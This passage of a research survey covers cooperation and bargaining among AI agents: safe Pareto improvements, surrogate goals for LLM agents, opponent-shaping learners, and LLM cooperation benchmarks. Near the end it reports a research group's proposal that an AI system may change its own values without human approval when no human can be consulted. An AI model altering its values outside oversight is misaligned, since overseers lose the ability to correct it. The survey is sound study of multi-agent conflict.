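| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Sending an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so both send one and risk a war.

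The parliaments trust their delegates' judgement but can't predict what the delegates will do. They can still gain by changing the instructions. Each parliament tells its delegate to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3, perhaps by tying the delegate's pay to that number. The delegates' choice and their own payoffs are then the same as before. If they would have started a war, they now both demand the desert through their leaders, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise the countries' payoffs stay the same.

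In the mixed equilibrium, for instance, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75 under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones. But the parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the new instructions are at least as good for both countries however the delegates would have played.

Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives a matching one, since a country that left its army at home unconditionally would be likely to be invaded. If the instructions don't match, the delegate sends the army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form a program equilibrium if the delegates' usual play gives each country at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to.

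The improvement is safe under two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action no matter what the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the units and zero points of the payoffs. These assumptions are plausible only if the delegates can't make further commitments of their own.

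Neither assumption requires the delegates to reach an equilibrium. But names can affect what delegates choose, as Schelling's focal points show, and a delegate might act more boldly when no soldiers are at risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision should count as part of the game. The two games would then no longer count as the same, so the guarantee would not cover them.

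### Redirecting a threat

One player can sometimes make a safe improvement alone by giving a delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the player cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who leaves his decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those ads.

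Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same, and the agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

Alice must believe that the agent will respond to both threats the same way, and she needs a reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, suggests designing an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

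An agent that understands the arrangement may fail to carry it out because it knows that burning money doesn't harm Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues tested several remedies in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much worse than training GPT-3.5 on examples or splitting the task into three prompts. In the three-prompt method, the model looks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method matched the model's usual responses about as well as training did and had fewer side effects on other tasks.

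In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, until the prompt included an instruction not to. The training experiments date from April 2024, so newer models may need less help. The study covers only the agent that receives the threat, and the scheme fails if Alice doesn't trust that agent or ignores the surrogate goal.

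### Improvements without delegates

A delegate's goals are hard to verify. When the people with a stake in the outcome make the decision themselves, their goals are even harder to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do.

In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Both could instead claim the whole seaway, including each other's waters. If only one of them then sent its navy, it would get 8 and the other would get −1, a higher total than they can reach by claiming only the disputed part. But neither would claim the whole seaway on its own initiative, because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage and gets −10.

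The countries agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and then run the lottery they promised in advance for that combination. If the first writes "navy" and the second writes "announcement", for example, both claim the whole seaway. The lottery then picks the first to send its navy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives them average payoffs of 5 and 2.

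| Choices | Usual payoffs | Average payoffs with the promised lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second chooses announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the countries should play the new game as they would have played the old one. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, which doesn't fit their formula.) A clash is still costly because the countries are now playing for themselves. If a clash were harmless, each would be more willing to write "navy", and the new game would no longer be equivalent to the old one.

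This method can't improve the Chicken game used earlier. The payoffs (3, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 5) are all Pareto-optimal, so a safe improvement must leave them unchanged. But any change of units and zero point that keeps 5, 3 and 1 the same also keeps the crash payoff at −5.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get around this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by bringing in an outside bettor. In the Chicken game, the drivers would write "swerve" or "straight" on paper. If both wrote "straight", they would both swerve, get 3 each, and each pay 8 to the bettor, leaving them with −5 each, as in a crash. They would carry out any other pair of choices as written.

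A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium sees a one in sixteen chance of receiving 16, and would pay up to 1 for it in advance. If the drivers sell it for 1 and split the money equally, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3. This works only if payoffs can be converted into money and the bettor can't influence the drivers. The drivers must also be unable to commit to going straight before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

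With such a bettor, a safe improvement exists unless every outcome the players might reach has the same total payoff and no other outcome has a higher total. To see how often other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Improvements were much more common and more valuable when the players could promise to pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the experiment is better evidence about which methods are more powerful than about how often bargainers could use them.

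The same reasoning can help an outsider who sets the rules for others, such as an auction designer. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, show how to infer that one game will turn out better than another without predicting the outcome of either. They consider equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Finding such comparisons can take a lot of computation, but they give an efficient method that works under natural assumptions like the two about delegates.

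### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program keeps its owner's original demand and adds a fallback:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the program acts as its owner originally intended.
2. If both renegotiate, each works out what would happen if they followed their original strategies.
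3. If that result is wasteful, each proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both owners.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise they carry out their original strategies.

In the earlier scheduling example, two insistent programs could both propose slot 3, which is worth 1 to each owner, instead of missing the meeting.

The proposals may not match if several improvements are possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. Suppose the leaders could also settle their clash over the desert by giving it to Aliceland peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this replacement for war, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other demands, since even the less attractive one is usually better than conflict. The players would still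 need a rule for cases where both are willing to accept the other's choice.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require a player to accept every outcome. Each program names a set of outcomes it accepts, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players need to agree on this rule, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule over another, much as neither has a reason to prefer a particular programming language.

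A player's set can include fallbacks in which the other player gets only what they would get by conceding fully. Adding these gives the other player no new reason to be stubborn. If both players add such fallbacks, their sets always overlap, and neither player gets less than they would by conceding fully.

"Conceding fully" here means accepting the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for oneself. In Chicken, that outcome is worth 1, so two drivers who both refuse to swerve are guaranteed at least 1 each instead of −5. In the demand game, it is worth 0, the same as disagreement. If both players claim 6 of the 10, they are guaranteed only 0, although either could have had 4 by accepting the other's claim.

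The proof also assumes that the players submit their programs independently and that each program can verify how the other would have responded to a different program. The players must be sure that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these fallbacks. They must also include a fallback whenever doing so leaves their expected payoff unchanged, and be able to make fine adjustments to outcomes, for instance by using lotteries. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even under these conditions, players may get no more than the guaranteed minimum.

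### Compared with a fair division

In the scheduling example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each owner, twice as much as slot 3. But an owner who expects the other to give way hopes for 3 and may reject the coin toss. That owner can still accept slot 3 as a fallback in case the other doesn't give way. Owners who sincerely disagree about fairness can accept this fallback too, because neither has to give up their claim.

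Insisting on safe improvements can rule out agreements that would raise both players' average payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which two players could always choose an outcome worth 3 to each. Suppose that otherwise they are equally likely to end up with (4, 0) or (0, 4), for an average of 2 each. Always choosing (3, 3) would raise both averages by more than any safe improvement could, but it is not safe itself, because whoever would have received 4 loses 1. If the players trusted and agreed on an estimate of the odds, they would do better to accept that risk.

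### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

A fallback can also encourage people to demand more, as insurance can encourage them to take risks. In the scheduling example without a fallback, insisting was better only if q, the probability that the other owner's program is flexible, was above 1/4. If every clash leads to slot 3, being flexible is worth 1 and insisting is worth 1 + 2q, so insisting is better whenever q is above 0. An owner who would have given way without the fallback may therefore insist. The other owner then gets 1 instead of 3, and would rather rule out the fallback in advance if that would make the first owner give way again.

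The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept safe improvements only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would if the other side refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would if it had known about the refusal before setting its demand.

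An agent that demands 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a fallback satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% from someone it knew would refuse the fallback. The owner who starts insisting in the scheduling example also violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers disagree about whether this condition is necessary.

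Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument for using safe improvements at all. The new instructions in the desert dispute are better than the original ones, but a country might do better still with entirely different instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by letting any program serve as the starting point for renegotiation.

### Keeping the option open

An early commitment can rule out a safe improvement before anyone has considered it. If two AI systems in a commitment race each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, the successors can use a fallback only if their instructions allow it.

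Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, developers forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the surviving system could never adopt one. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human. It thinks this would add very little risk, but the system would have to judge correctly when the exception applies.

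An agent may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about money being burned has a reason to avoid demands that would provoke threats to burn it. If it sets its demands first, it may demand too much because it does not yet have anything to lose from those threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. Its research agenda includes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they understand safe improvements when someone explains them. It also plans to study when agents would choose to use these improvements, persuade AI companies to preserve the option where this takes little effort, and prepare for AI systems to take over more of the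 research. So far, it has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. It is also unsure how much it can learn about later models by testing current ones.

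## Learning agents trained apart and then paired

Many AI agents learn to bargain through reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen. Researchers often train two agents together and then test the same pair, which is called self-play. But if two companies train negotiating agents separately, the agents first meet after training. Cross-play tests how well agents do with a partner they did not train with.

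In 2021, Stastny and colleagues compared self-play and cross-play in social dilemmas and bargaining problems. Agents that had learned to cooperate in a dilemma usually also cooperated with agents trained separately. In the bargaining problems, agents that had learned different ideas of fairness often failed to agree. This early experiment used small neural networks and two learning methods from 2017 that have many successors.

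### Two ways to learn reciprocity

A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a learner that accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive learning step, and adjusts θ₁ to raise its payoff after that step:

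$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Here η is the size of the step the learner expects the other agent to take. That step depends on θ₁, so the learner can choose its own behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the other agent learns from retaliation that defecting lowers its reward, and two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat.

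In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) instead built reciprocity into their agent by hand. They studied games with many small moves, where no single action counts as cooperating. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, first learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs, and a selfish policy for punishing. With a partner, it follows the cooperative policy and tracks the partner's total gain from departing from that policy. Once that gain passes a threshold, the agent punishes for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again. On the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, a defector gains 2 and each round of mutual defection costs 2, so the punishment would last two rounds.

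All of this depends on knowing what the cooperative policy is. Lerer and Peysakhovich noted that players also have a coordination problem if they can cooperate in several ways that split the gains differently, but left that problem for later work.

### Four games and two standards

Stastny and colleagues changed the tit-for-tat agent so that its cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. They used two welfare functions, the sum of the payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. LOLA does not take a welfare function, so they sorted trained LOLA agents by the outcome each pair had reached.

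They tested both methods in four environments:

- **The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.**
- **The Coin Game**, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid. Any coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone.
- **The repeated asymmetric Battle of the Sexes** used earlier, in which the sum of the payoffs favours Bach (4, 1) and the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky (2, 2).
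- **A bargaining version of the Coin Game.** The players can take a "cooperation coin" only together, and it benefits one of them more. Each can take a "disagreement coin" of their own colour alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest sum, while a concern for equality allows the disadvantaged player an occasional disagreement coin.

To compare the games, they scored each pair by the share it achieved of the possible improvement over a complete failure to cooperate. They used whichever of the two welfare functions gave the pair the higher score, so a pair could score 1 by doing perfectly on either.

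In the two dilemmas, cooperation mostly carried over to cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, LOLA agents did worse in cross-play because different training runs had settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes. Each outcome worked well for the pair that had learned it, but agents from different runs went to different concerts when paired.

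In the bargaining Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents' scores also depended on which player used which standard. Pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 (for the sum) or 0.95 (for the inequality-averse function). When the first player used the sum and the second used the inequality-averse function, the score was 0.12, but when they swapped standards it was 0.92. After the swap, each player probably had the standard that favoured the other, so neither took anything the other would object to. Such generosity would not help in Battle of the Sexes, where two players who each go to the other's favourite concert still miss each other.

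The contrast between shared and different standards is also clearer than it would be if all runs had been kept, because Stastny and colleagues discarded some Battle of the Sexes runs that were supposed to maximise the sum of payoffs but learned to meet at Stravinsky instead. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned similar, fairly equal outcomes, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when standards clash.

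### Mistaking another standard for cheating

The tit-for-tat agent detects cheating by checking whether its partner gained by departing from the expected action. Suppose the first player's agent expects to meet at Bach and the second player's agent goes to Stravinsky. The second player gets 0 instead of 1, so the first agent measures a gain of −1 and detects no cheating. It changes its behavior only when it detects cheating, so it keeps going to Bach, and the two agents can miss each other indefinitely.

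In the bargaining Coin Game, the agent makes the opposite mistake. A player who takes a disagreement coin gains from it, so an agent that maximises the sum may treat this as defection and punish it, even though the other player may only be following a policy that its designers consider fair. With perfect punishment, neither player gets any coins.

As a repair, Stastny and colleagues proposed an agent that accepts a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only if the departure looks like real defection.

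Suppose two such agents in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes both accept either concert, and each picks again at random after a mismatch. They match half the time, so they need two attempts on average. They are equally likely to end up at either concert, so their expected payoffs in a long game are about 3 and 1.5, close to what a fair coin toss would give them. In the experiment, agents failed to coordinate in this game only when their sets shared no welfare function. In the bargaining Coin Game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the first player's agent accepted both standards, and to 0.69 when only the second player's did.

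### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts several standards will end up following its partner's standard if the partner accepts only one. The table shows the long-run payoffs in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, excluding the first few mismatches.

| | Second accepts only Stravinsky | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First accepts only Bach** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

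The designers are now playing a form of Chicken, in which building an inflexible agent, which accepts only one concert, corresponds to going straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each designer does this a third of the time, so one pair in nine never agrees. Stastny and colleagues describe accepting more standards as an improvement that leaves neither player worse off, but on these payoffs that holds only against an inflexible partner. Against a flexible partner, a player who switches from accepting one concert to accepting both gets 3 instead of 4.

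They also show that better tuning cannot remove the trade-off. Suppose the first player's agent normally meets its partner at Bach but gives way to one that insists on Stravinsky. The second player can then get 2 by insisting instead of 1 by going along, so meeting at Bach is no longer an equilibrium. To remove this incentive, the first agent must give way no more than half the time. But if it then meets a partner that always insists, each player averages at most 1, instead of the 2 each would get if the first agent always gave way.

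*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives a simple example of this kind of exploitation. In Battle of the Sexes, agents that did not change their behaviour when they earned nothing got their preferred equilibrium against every learning agent. They did well because their partners adapted. If two of these agents with different preferred equilibria had been paired, neither would have adapted to the other.

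The flexible agents also had advantages that real bargainers may lack. Each knew the other's payoffs, which it needed to measure gains from cheating, but a real owner may have reason to misreport them. The designers wrote the list of acceptable welfare functions and the switching rule by hand, and an agent cannot recognise a reasonable standard that is missing from its list. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents that can discuss which principles to use, but did not build any.

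### LOLA and its successors in Chicken

Even in Chicken, which has an obvious fair outcome, LOLA does very badly when both drivers use it. A simplified one-round version shows why. The first driver goes straight with probability p and the second with probability q. With the payoffs used here, raising p changes the first driver's payoff at a rate of 2 − 8q, so a naive learner raises p whenever q is below 1/4. LOLA adds η(16 + 64p) to this rate, because going straight more often teaches the other driver to swerve.

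If η is 0.1 and the two drivers start out alike, the total is 3.6 − 1.6p, which is positive for every p. Each driver therefore learns to go straight more and more often until a crash is certain. Both drivers use LOLA, so each one's update assumes that the other will learn to swerve.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same thing in the repeated game. In its version, each driver gets −100 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. Two LOLA learners averaged −86, even though they trained together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged −1.09, close to the −1 for full cooperation. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) gives an example in which a LOLA learner with a higher η gets one with a lower η to swerve. A designer could therefore gain by setting η high, as long as the other designer doesn't.

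Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, learns to influence a partner over many learning steps without a model of how the partner learns. It got nearly the best possible result against a naive driver, and two M-FOS drivers avoided crashing. To achieve this, they trained each agent mostly against naive learners, then gradually replaced those with another M-FOS agent. They took the idea from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, in which players start from the same guess about each other and adjust from there. Developers who work separately would need another way to reach the same starting point.

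Influencing a partner's learning also works with language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small models to play repeated games. In Chicken, two naive learners settled on one driver yielding, but which one yielded varied between runs. When one model learned to shape the other, the pair always reached the equilibrium that favoured the shaper, with average payoffs of 2.98 for the shaper and 1.01 for its partner. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. Shaping therefore solved the selection problem in both games, though in Chicken the shaper gained at its partner's expense. They paired each shaper with a naive learner and did not test pairs of shapers.

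### Newer methods and the games they use

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to produce reciprocity. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player could expect on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions with a high advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

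$$A^{1}_{t}+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{1}_{k}\Big)A^{2}_{t},$$

where A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, the agent learns to avoid them.

Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a negotiation game, but they changed its rules. In the original, players who fail to agree get nothing. In the new version, every negotiation gives a reward, and players whose combined claims exceed what is available receive shares in proportion to their claims. Two players who both claim 6 of 10 therefore get 5 each, whereas in the demand game they would get nothing. This gives agents something to learn from in every round, but it also removes the need to agree.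 The game becomes a social dilemma in which each player is tempted to claim items that the other values more. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used the same rule in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, when they applied Advantage Alignment to language models.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses no special learning rule. Its agents adapt during a game from the history of play, without changing their networks. In training, each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind it faced. This variety taught agents to find a best reply to almost anyone. It also made them open to extortion, because a partner could make cooperation their best reply while keeping most of the gains. When two agents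 tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. Agents that trained only with other learners, or that knew who they were facing, ended up defecting.

Mutual extortion may have this good result only in dilemmas. In Chicken, two drivers who learn to exploit each other's willingness to swerve could both end up going straight, as LOLA learners do.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule. The rule, DUOS, needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the moves it has seen the other player make.

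| Method | Games | Partners in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game, altered negotiation game, shared apple orchard | rival methods, with ten training runs of each, in the Coin Game and negotiation; copies and exploiters in the orchard | cooperated with its own kind and resisted constant defectors |
| Advantage Alignment for language models, Piche and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, two games of dividing items | greedy agents, including one that trained against it | higher joint payoffs, without being open to exploitation |
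| In-context inference, Weis and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma | other learners and fixed strategies | cooperated with other learners |
| DUOS, Lee and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coin Game | rival methods; its own kind, including other training runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma | highest average score in the tournament |

So cross-play has become more common, but none of these tests paired agents with conflicting standards of fairness in an asymmetric bargaining problem. Even in dilemmas, good results in self-play don't always carry over to cross-play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired M-FOS with SHAPER, a simplified version of it, in a grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma. Each method earned about 16 when paired with an agent using the same method, but when the two methods were paired with each other, SHAPER earned 7.3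 and M-FOS 5.1.

DUOS also has a welfare function built into its training. When two copies train together, Lee and colleagues score each by the average of both players' payoffs. Averaging is harmless in a symmetric dilemma, but in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes it would favour Bach. A developer working for the second player could reasonably train with a different score.

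## Language models given the same mechanisms in different games

A language model can read the rules of almost any game, along with the terms of a contract, and choose an action straight away, whereas a reinforcement learner has to be trained separately for each game. Researchers can therefore put the same language models into different games with the same mechanisms and compare the results. Mechanisms called contracts did best in one set of social dilemmas, worst in a Stag Hunt, and caused crashes in Chicken.

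### GPT-4 and its successors

Akata and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The journal version added human players. The models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, where self-interest pays, and worse in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it defected in every round after a single defection by its partner, much like a player using grim trigger.

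That is a reasonable way to avoid exploitation, but similar strategies don't help in Battle of the Sexes, where GPT-4 failed to follow a partner that alternated between the two concerts. On the payoffs used here, a player who follows such a partner averages 2.5 a round, while one who always goes to their own favourite concert meets the partner every other round and averages 1.5.

These models are now very old. The two benchmarks below include models from as late as the end of 2025, but neither includes a repeated Battle of the Sexes, so they don't show whether newer models have learned to take turns. Newer models still have trouble coordinating in a single round. Cobben and colleagues had 15 models play one-shot Battle of the Sexes scenarios against copies of themselves, and the copies matched 47% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at 68%.

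### Four mechanisms in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not give the game or its actions recognisable names.

All four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, were social dilemmas with a single equilibrium. In a public goods game, three players could contribute to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers could each gain by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both prices to the minimum.

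The models played each game alone and with each of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players met new partners each round and saw their recent record. A fuller version added the records of the partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player could hand over its move to a mediator, which chose an action according to how many players had done so.
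- **Contracts.** Players could agree to pay each other for particular actions. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.

For mediation and contracts, the models first designed the terms. Each proposed a version, all voted for any they approved of, and a random draw settled ties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. With the payoffs used here, each player gets 3 if both delegate, while a player who stays out when the other delegates gets at most 1.

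The table shows the averages. In the middle two columns, 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The third column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Four dilemmas | Dilemmas, after simulated selection | Stag Hunt: average payoff (5 if both hunt stag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 3.67 |
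| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 4.79 |
| Reputation | 32% | – | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 4.33 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning first, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the lack of cooperation. With a mechanism, most decisions were still at least partly self-interested, according to a language model that classified the reasoning. The models' reasoning evidently took into account that cooperating could now raise their own payoffs.

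Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and defected 80% to 100% of the time against one who had just defected. More information made the results worse, as did a higher chance of further rounds, which should have made a good reputation more valuable.

The simulated selection looks very encouraging in large part because of the games chosen. In a dilemma with a working mechanism, models that cooperate with each other earn the most, so they spread. In Chicken, a model that always went straight would earn the most among models that swerve, and would spread until crashes became common enough to stop it.

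The averages also don't show how widely gains varied between models. Under contracts, GPT-4o received 45% of the cooperative gain and Gemini without reasoning received 114%, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated.

### Which outcomes the mechanisms can support

In Theorem 1, Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all four mechanisms can improve on any Nash equilibrium of the original game if there is a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to it. With mediation or contracts, the players can get the payoffs of that combination in equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.

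The proof works like grim trigger. Everyone plays the better combination, and if anyone departs from it, everyone goes back to the original equilibrium. A mediator does this within a single round. It plays the better combination if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium for the players who delegated. A contract can promise a large payment from each of the other players to anyone who does their part. If everyone does, the payments cancel out.

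Nothing in the theorem requires the game to be a dilemma, so it also applies to the other games in this report:

| Game | Original equilibrium | What the theorem then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect: 1, 1 | both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt hare: 3, 3 | both hunt stag: 4, 4 |
| Chicken | both randomise: 2.5, 2.5 | both swerve: 3, 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | both randomise: 1.2, 1.2 | both at Bach: 3, 2; both at Stravinsky: 2, 3 |
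| Demand game | both claim 10: 0, 0 | every division that gives both players something |

The theorem points to one outcome in the first three games, but in Battle of the Sexes it supports both matching outcomes equally well. Both were already equilibria, so the theorem doesn't help the players choose between them.

Suppose a contract makes each player pay the other 4 if the other goes to Bach. If both go, the payments cancel and they get 3 and 2 as usual. A player who goes to Stravinsky while the other goes to Bach gets −4, and one who goes to Bach alone gets 4, so going to Bach is best for each player whatever the other does. A contract that rewards going to Stravinsky works the same way. Either contract would settle where they meet, but the players first have to agree on which one to sign.

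The theorem also covers only combinations of actions, not lotteries between them, so it doesn't apply to a fair coin toss, although broader folk theorems do. It doesn't rule out bad equilibria either. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in their dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract.

In Battle of the Sexes, the voting procedure would help players more than the theorem does. Each player could propose a mediator that takes both of them to that player's favourite concert, and approve only that proposal. The vote would be tied, and a random draw would pick either proposal with equal probability, for an average payoff of 2.5 each. Tewolde and colleagues added the vote partly because agents facing several similar proposals would struggle to agree on one. Here, the random draw would make that choice for them, and the mediator would only carry it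 out.

The mediator's design can also determine whether it works. In these experiments, it had to play the same action for everyone who delegated to it. In the demand game, it could therefore make only equal claims, so players could use it to split the sum evenly but not to reach any other division.

### The ranking reversed in the Stag Hunt

Tewolde and colleagues included a Stag Hunt as a baseline. All the mechanisms helped on average, but their ranking was almost exactly the reverse of that in the dilemmas. Both versions of reputation helped most, followed by repetition, mediation and then contracts.

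This makes sense because players in a Stag Hunt mainly need assurance that others will hunt stag, and a record of past stag hunting gives them that. In a dilemma, a player could gain by cheating even a partner with a perfect record, so changing the payoffs is more useful than reassurance.

Contracts failed to solve the Stag Hunt for two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Both averaged 3.53 with contracts, compared with 3.25 and 3.56 respectively without any mechanism. The other four models averaged between 4.53 and 4.94 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but in the dilemmas Qwen3-30B did better with contracts than with any other mechanism, receiving 78% of the cooperative gain, so it could evidently use contracts in games where players are tempted to defect.

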